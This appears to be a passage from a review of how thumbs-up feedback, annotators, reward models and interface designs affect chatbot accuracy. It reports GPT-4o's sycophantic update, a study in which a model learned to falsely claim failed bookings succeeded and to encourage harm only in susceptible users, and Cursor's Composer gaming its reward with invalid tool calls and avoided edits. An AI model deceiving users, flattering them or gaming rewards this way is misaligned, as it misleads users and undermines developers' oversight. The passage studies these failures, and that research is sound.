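The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term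 feedback".

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes a test that removed only the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that data.

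OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were poor evidence because the A/B test measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

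OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. That version was also one of "the last couple of" updates that CEO Sam Altman described as too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

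OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial phase for volunteers and announce even small updates. It still considered thumbs data useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and did not promise to stop training on it. In the first post, OpenAI instead promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

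In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, it updated the model to recognise users in distress more reliably. Some users found the new model cold, and OpenAI later let them choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". The company still faced the commercial pressure behind its April decision. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

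OpenAI also uses feedback in a way that doesn't reward approval, by testing GPT-6 Astra on the conversations that users had flagged for errors.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training a model for user approval. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on its own best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers chose four situations where they expected problems: users tempted by harmful behaviour, users unsure whether to take a risk, political questions, and bookings.

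In the first tests, the model could get good ratings from every simulated user by behaving badly. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful behaviour, played down risks and agreed with extreme political views. In the restaurant booking test, which is the closest to an ordinary wrong answer, the booking system failed, but users couldn't see the error message and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real user might not find out until they got to the restaurant, long after rating the conversation.

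In the test on harmful behaviour, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. A model that treated everyone alike would have gained little by encouraging such behaviour, because the other 98% preferred sound advice. But the model received notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Paid annotators are harder to target this way, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

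Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. When another AI filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but started to talk users out of making them.

Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini simulated the user ratings, following the researchers' instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. The notes also made susceptible users fairly easy to identify. The results therefore show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with real people as supporting evidence, but the re-examination that Carroll later co-wrote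 has weakened that evidence.

### Which Claude conversations users rate highly

Real ratings show a milder version of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

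The finding about thumbs up comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The frequencies in the table come from the 1.5 million conversations, as given in Anthropic's summary of the paper, and the last two columns come from the rated sample.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that it had happened |
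| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality: the user may come to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action: the user leaves personal decisions or messages to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Part of the drop in the last column results from the method, which used what users wrote as signs that a distortion had happened. For actions, these signs often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs up. For beliefs, the signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

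The exception for reality distortion matters most for correctness, because users have no reason to rate a conversation lower when it confirms their false beliefs. In these conversations, the AI usually validated something the user already believed or suspected, and rarely invented the falsehood itself.

The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect people giving better ratings to personal conversations than to technical ones. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, and many of these conversations may not have caused any.

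Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models (the paper calls it a preference model) favours disempowering answers. They used 360 artificial prompts, selected because they tended to elicit such answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best. Letting it choose from more answers didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones. It didn't favour disempowering answers as users' ratings did, but it wouldn't have corrected a model that already tended to give them. The AI that classified the answers sometimes treated similar ones differently for no apparent reason.

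### When users know something the model doesn't

A written reply can contain information that a thumbs up lacks. For example, a programmer may report that the code crashed or that the answer ignored a required format.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such comments help a model repair its answer. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about programming, maths and logic, and had an AI make four flawed versions of each, each with a different type of error. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. Two other models then tried to improve the 2,000 flawed answers, with or without a comment on the error.

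| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle rows come from a smaller set of cases. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives lower figures (42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with a full one) than its table, but the gain is similar.

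Even a bare complaint helped, and the smaller model benefited most. However, the AI that planted the errors also wrote the comments, so the experiment measures the value of an accurate correction rather than how often users give one. The statistics learners, for example, reported few of their chatbot's errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 comments from real conversations, leaving out those that expressed only a personal preference. Gemini resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%. These results are weaker evidence because an AI judge checked only whether the revision did what the user asked, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user could count as a success. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human check.

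The experiment also found that AI judges, which developers often use in place of annotators, can fail to recognize corrections. When only the revision made with a comment fixed the planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 81% of the time if Qwen had written both versions, but only 55% if Gemini 3 Flash had. Otherwise, it called a tie or preferred the version that still contained the error. A developer who used such a judge to choose which user comments to keep could discard many good corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users supply information the models don't have, although they didn't train a model on that information.

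### Training on what users do next

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models on users' replies. Their method uses a model's ability to improve an answer once it has seen the user's response. For each word or piece of a word in the original answer, it calculates

signal = log(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

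Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable. If one of them fell from 40% to 10%, its signal would be log(10%/40%), or about −1.39. No annotator or separate reward model has to score the answer.

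The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Most scores rose or stayed about the same. Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key, the four models' scores changed by −0.1 to +0.8 percentage points. The training therefore improved how the models responded more than how often they got facts right.

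The method also depends on users' replies being right, or on the model not following them when they are wrong. If a user objects to a correct answer and the model would change it in response, training on the exchange makes the correct answer less likely. Older models such as Claude 1.3 easily changed correct answers when users objected.

Programmers can often test an answer by running it, which makes their reactions more informative. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had already trained its Tab model to offer suggestions that users would accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor extended this approach to Composer, a model that edits code. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13%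 fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company doesn't report sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided bad scores. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor started counting the invalid requests as failures. It also changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

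## Labelling and training methods that reward correctness

Cursor closed its loopholes after Composer had found them. Developers can also try to keep wrong answers from earning rewards in the first place by collecting better labels, helping labellers or replacing their opinions with automatic checks.

### Rating accuracy separately

Because a vote alone doesn't show whether the annotator noticed an error, some developers also ask about accuracy. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains language models, published its instructions to annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales, including correctness and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for problems such as incorrect or missing information. They then rank the two answers and give a short reason. They may look up facts with a search engine but may not use AI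 tools.

Three to five people judged each of about 40,000 pairs. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can't remove an error that every annotator missed.

A reward model trained on all the new data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a modest gain over the 77.3% the same model scored when trained on NVIDIA's previous dataset. RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer the better answer regardless of its style. Training on the multilingual part alone gave 82.4%, but that was the best of several combinations the researchers tried. These scores don't show what the separate correctness rating contributed, because the prompts also changed between the two datasets and the reward models learned from the overall ranking, not from the correctness ratings.

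*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, ranks answers by correctness first. Annotators judge whether each answer is correct and also say which they prefer, but their preference decides the ranking only when both answers are correct or both are incorrect. A friendly tax guide with the wrong deadline would therefore lose to a one-line answer with the right one, as long as the annotator knew that the date was wrong.

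Asking annotators about accuracy doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers about specific types of error, and assertive writing still swayed their judgments. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted factual errors in one answer from each pair of long answers. Non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the answer without planted errors in about 77% of the rest.

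Breaking answers into single claims might help annotators notice such errors. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lists the claims of two answers side by side, fades the less relevant ones and links similar ones. In a test with 160 people, accuracy, measured as agreement with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, rose by 4.7%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer. Wu's participants matched those labels only 56% of the time, so the interface may have increased agreement with earlier annotators without helping people judge correctness.

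NVIDIA's annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and questions that needed knowledge from after July 2024. This avoids some doubtful labels, but the reward model gets no examples from the subjects where a wrong answer can do the most harm.

### Specialist annotators

NVIDIA required people labelling its science questions to have a relevant degree, and people labelling its programming questions to have work experience in software. The results show no clear benefit from this. A reward model trained only on the science labels scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than one trained only on the general labels (78.4% against 77.1%), with about a quarter as much data. It scored slightly lower (68.9% against 69.7%) on JudgeBench, which also tests how well models tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

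A reward model trained only on the programmers' labels chose the right program in 65.5% of RM-Bench's coding comparisons, compared with 68.5% for the one trained on science labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this, because they told the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Experts who can spot a bug may still choose the program that contains it if it is tidier and the guidelines tell them to consider style.

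Experts also disagree with one another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 pairs of answers that two crowd workers and two screened experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, which shows that one expert's vote is an unreliable standard. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The dataset has no answer key, so these figures don't show which group was right more often.

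Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the data in the same order. A developer who only wants to rank a few models might therefore not need to pay for experts. The choice of annotators matters more for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs, although Jha didn't train one to measure the effect.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

Even a careful expert usually rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating measures what the person expects to happen, and that the answer itself shapes the expectation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome first. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

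immediate rating = Σ (probability the user gives each outcome) × (value of that outcome)

hindsight rating = Σ (probability the simulator gives each outcome) × (value of that outcome)

Overselling can raise the immediate rating, but a chatbot can raise the hindsight rating only by changing what the user does, because the simulator works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims.

In the main test, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then buys one or none. The simulator then reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. An evaluator picks which of two such episodes had the better service, and training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred episode. Llama 3.1 70B served as both simulator and evaluator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In one example, none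 of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight said so, but the one trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. "Utility" in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

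| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a thumbs up at that point would barely have helped a developer tell them apart. The improvement from hindsight training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50.

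The comparison is limited because a language model supplied both kinds of training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people's immediate ratings would have worsened the chatbot's answers. Participants also chose from set questions and read prepared replies. The outcome was easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. By contrast, if the simulator and the chatbot had the same wrong date for a tax deadline, the simulator would predict no fine and the wrong answer would get a good rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages would need more elaborate simulation.

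### Critics, debates and search results

Another approach gives the rater an AI assistant. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques of code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), it caught many more planted bugs than the company's contractors did, although the contractors had programming experience and took a median of 50 minutes per task. However, people working with the critic didn't outperform the critic alone, and a more thorough critic also reports more problems that don't exist.

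Raters can also read a debate between two models. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, but the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Later work that removed this advantage found no consistent benefit over letting judges answer directly. Carro and colleagues, however, found that human judges did improve without any hidden text. When they had several people vote independently and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

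Training a model takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers would often need AI judges. Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

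In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution during training, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. This reduced reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge.

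*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the most detailed evidence on what a rater should see. In the study, people checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes. But people did better than the AI (71% against 61%) on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

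The researchers then showed separate groups different parts of the AI's work on sentences it was uncertain about. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than unaided people, because they mostly relied on the assistant. When people saw only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%.

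When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, individuals working unaided judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The method is also slow. People using the evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour. If a 20-sentence answer contains three uncertain sentences and five people rate each one, checking it takes about an hour of human work.

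Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people added little to the AI's accuracy. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17 percentage points when the AI was right and a statistically insignificant five points when the AI was wrong. On the full set of questions, having unaided people answer those the AI was uncertain about raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was of little use in identifying them.

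### Checks that don't depend on opinion

For some tasks, developers can train a model without human raters. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each result with an answer key, runs the code against tests or sends the proof to a proof checker. Attempts that pass earn a reward, regardless of how attractive their layout is. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correctness directly also made the models less misleading.

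The checks are sometimes wrong too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the answer key leaves out a valid alternative. A test suite covers only some inputs, so an incorrect program can pass it. A proof checker verifies every step, but someone has to write the statement in a formal language first, and that version may not quite match what the user asked.

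Many questions have no such check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which needs creativity and pace that no program can mark. Other questions have a right answer that nobody knows in time, such as whether a treatment will work for a particular patient. A program can only partly check a long report, because it can look up each claim but has no answer key listing everything the report should have mentioned.

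Searching the web for each claim can help an AI judge choose between answers. In an experiment by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with a fact-checking tool. With a more detailed prompt, the tool helped much less, raising the figure from 78% to 80%.

Using such checks as a training reward is riskier because a model can learn to score well without becoming more accurate. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested several methods that train models to be factual. One reward rose with the number of filler claims because it gave much more weight to truth than to relevance, so a model could score higher by adding true but useless sentences without correcting an error in its main point. Other rewards favoured a particular format or short answers.

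### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Grading against an answer key can also encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under this kind of grading is never to abstain.

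*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares this to exams that reward students for bluffing. It proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions, so that the model knows how sure it must be before answering. A penalty can enforce a target t. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, then a model whose chance of being right is p can expect

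p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

| Chance of being right | Expected points, no penalty | Expected points, 75% target | Best choice with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | "I don't know" |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
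| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The paper recommends adding these targets to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would not stop the other tests from rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis already subtracts wrong answers from right ones in its factual-recall test, which is equivalent to a target of 50%.

The drawback is that the model will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right. For every ten answers it withholds at 60% confidence, it gives up about six correct ones to avoid four wrong ones. That makes sense for questions about drug doses but would annoy people doing a film quiz, so no single target suits every use. The model also needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. If the developer then trains it on ordinary preference votes, users' dislike of admitted ignorance could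 push it back towards guessing.

### Testing the reward model

Developers still need a reward model for questions without an automatic check, so researchers test reward models on pairs where they know which answer is better. In RewardBench, the first widely used test, the correct maths solutions happened to put the final answer in a box while the incorrect ones used a different format, so a reward model could score well without checking any maths. By 2025 the top models scored above 95% on RewardBench.

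*RM-Bench* (2024) aims to remove such shortcuts. For each of its chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers changed as little as one word to make it wrong. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Matching every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The "hard" comparisons pair a right answer with a wrong one that is longer or more elaborately formatted.

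The best of nearly 40 reward models in the original test scored 70.1% overall but 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where random guessing would score 50%. NVIDIA's models did much better in 2025. The table shows how often two of them chose a short correct answer.

| Short right answer against | Trained on English labels | Trained on multilingual labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short wrong answer | 84.6% | 84.7% |
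| Long wrong answer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, formatted wrong answer | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two models were equally good at recognising the better answer when style didn't indicate which one it was. Extra length and formatting lowered the English model's score by about 30 points and the multilingual model's by eight. NVIDIA also built reward models that write a critique before giving a score. The best reached 85.5% overall by averaging 32 attempts, but even one attempt takes more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model, so these models are impractical for most training.

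*RewardBench 2* (2025) makes the task harder by offering four answers instead of two. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the leading models when the benchmark's table appeared, averaged 78.4%. It scored 79.9% on factual questions and 50.0% on following precise instructions.

A reward model's better score on these tests doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.3 70B with both reward models from the table. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which had been far less influenced by style. Arena-Hard relies on an AI judge that may also favor long, formatted answers, so the result doesn't show which chatbot was right more often.

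## Interface designs that help users catch errors

Even well-trained chatbots give some wrong answers, so designers add features such as a checking button, a confidence label or a second answer to help users catch them. These features help if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier experiment that highlighted the parts of an answer where the model's uncertainty was high. The highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

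### Checking buttons

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, found that people trusted a chatty chatbot more, and also tested a way to restore their doubts. The 477 participants in the preregistered experiment thought they were trying out a new health assistant. It gave all of them false information, such as the claim, reported by McVerry, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the chattier version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter.

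There were four groups of participants. The first had no way to check a claim, and the second saw only a cue they couldn't act on. The third had to press a button to check the information before continuing, and the fourth could choose whether to press it.

People trusted the chatty version more because it seemed less mechanical, not because they thought it was more accurate or objective. The cue alone barely changed their trust, but those who ran the check found the information less credible and trusted the assistant less. The abstract doesn't report the size of these effects.

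Век reports that 61 of 122 people used the check when it was optional, which limits how much an optional check can achieve. Suppose people accept 80% of false claims without help, and the check exposes every false claim. If half of them use it, the group still accepts 40% of false claims. Making the check compulsory would reduce that to zero, but if the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, 19 of every 20 checks would only confirm a correct answer.

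The experiment tested checking only on false information, so it did not measure how checking affects people's trust in correct answers. A reliable check should increase that trust, but an unreliable one could lead people to reject some correct answers.

Sending people to a search engine is riskier than giving them a verdict. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Knowing how chatbots work may protect people better. In the researchers' own study, participants who understood chatbots better were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

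### Confidence and source labels

Everyone sees a label, including people who would never press a button. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, tested labels they call factuality indicators on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person looked at a screenshot of one question and answer for at least 30 seconds and then rated it. The questions covered three topics with different stakes.

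| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do you care for a snake plant? | Let the soil dry between waterings; indirect light | Water every day; direct sunlight |
| How fast does a 2 kg block accelerate under a force of 4 newtons? | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| What is the usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug? | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

One group saw no indicator. The other groups each saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence about how widely accepted the answer was. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of correctness, so a wrong answer could carry a high-confidence label.

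Participants first rated the answer's accuracy without knowing whether it was right. Among those who saw a confidence level, right answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked high-confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was right, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

The label had a similar effect on ratings of right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Accurate labels would do better, but the difference would still be small. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the two effects would have added up to a gap of about 0.31 points, or a third of a standard deviation. Confidence-matched wording seemed to help more in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although their participants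 judged 40 answers each and could compare them.

The type of indicator mattered even less. No two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and having no indicator often made no difference. People trusted confidence labels and source icons slightly more than percentages. They rated the medical answers, both right and wrong, as less accurate than the others whichever confidence indicator they saw.

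The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The effect of the indicators disappeared, and participants now trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. Someone who already knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a label, so this result doesn't mean that indicators stop working over time. The experiment recorded ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show how many wrong answers people would have followed.

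The effects may be weak partly because people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Questions before the answer

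Many chatbots now ask about a user's needs before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these questions change how well people spot mistakes in the answer.

The researchers first ran a pilot study to choose the type of mistake. Twenty-one people each evaluated a correct response, a response that broke one of their stated requirements, and a response with a factual error that contradicted its supporting source. Six people caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main study because so few people noticed them that any effect of the questions would have been hard to see. The main results therefore concern mistakes that people could find by comparing the response with a list of requirements on the same screen.

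In the main study, 180 people considered three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each person got one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. Half of the people first answered two questions about their preferences, and the response followed their choices. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. A faulty response then recommended a lock they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

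The table includes d′ (how well people told right responses from wrong ones) and c (how ready they were to accept a response, right or wrong), both calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | No questions | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
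| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

When the chatbot asked questions before responding, people were much more likely to accept any response, but their ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones hardly changed. Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because people had less reason to request changes to suit their tastes. They made such requests for 11% of responses when the chatbot had asked questions first, compared with 19% when it hadn't.

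The balance also depends on the error rate. If 5% of responses were wrong and people behaved the same way, then for every 100 responses, the questions would lead people to accept about 14 more right ones and fewer than one more wrong one. The questions would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong response were about 22 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is easy to imagine when the response is about a drug dose but not when it is about a pair of earbuds.

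The harm was concentrated in the topics the chatbot had asked about. People accepted 60% of responses with a mistake in one of those topics, but only 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, close to the 39% in the group that was asked no questions. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a topic they had discussed (23% versus 37%).

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may skim a paragraph that visibly reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate the two, because the chatbot always followed the preferences it had asked about. Either way, a developer could have the system check those parts of the answer more carefully, since it can identify them from the questions it asked.

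At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether people had noticed it. People who said they had suspected something without identifying it had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing and 24% for those who said they had noticed the specific mistake. Hindsight may have affected these reports, but they suggest that a vague doubt rarely changes what people do. A design that makes users more uneasy may therefore prevent few mistakes unless it also shows them what to check.

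### Several answers at once

A chatbot asked the same question twice may give two different answers. Most products show only one, so the user never learns that the other was possible. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more than one answer.

The 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages, which came from GPT-3.5, so that the correct and incorrect versions had the same structure and similar supporting details. Only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed the answer without help.

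People who read conflicting passages understood the information better but thought less of the AI's abilities. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. When the researchers estimated the results for a more accurate model, the benefit of showing two passages grew and the harm to people's opinion of the AI shrank. Three passages lowered both comprehension and people's opinion of the AI.

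However, the questions tested whether readers understood the main answer and details of the passages, not whether they could detect errors. A reader could understand both passages and see that they conflict without knowing which country was correct.

Showing several answers also can't expose a mistake that all of them share. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions twice. It answers 80 of them correctly both times. On 12, it is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer. On the other eight, it has learned something false, such as a tax deadline from an outdated web page, and gives the same wrong answer every time.

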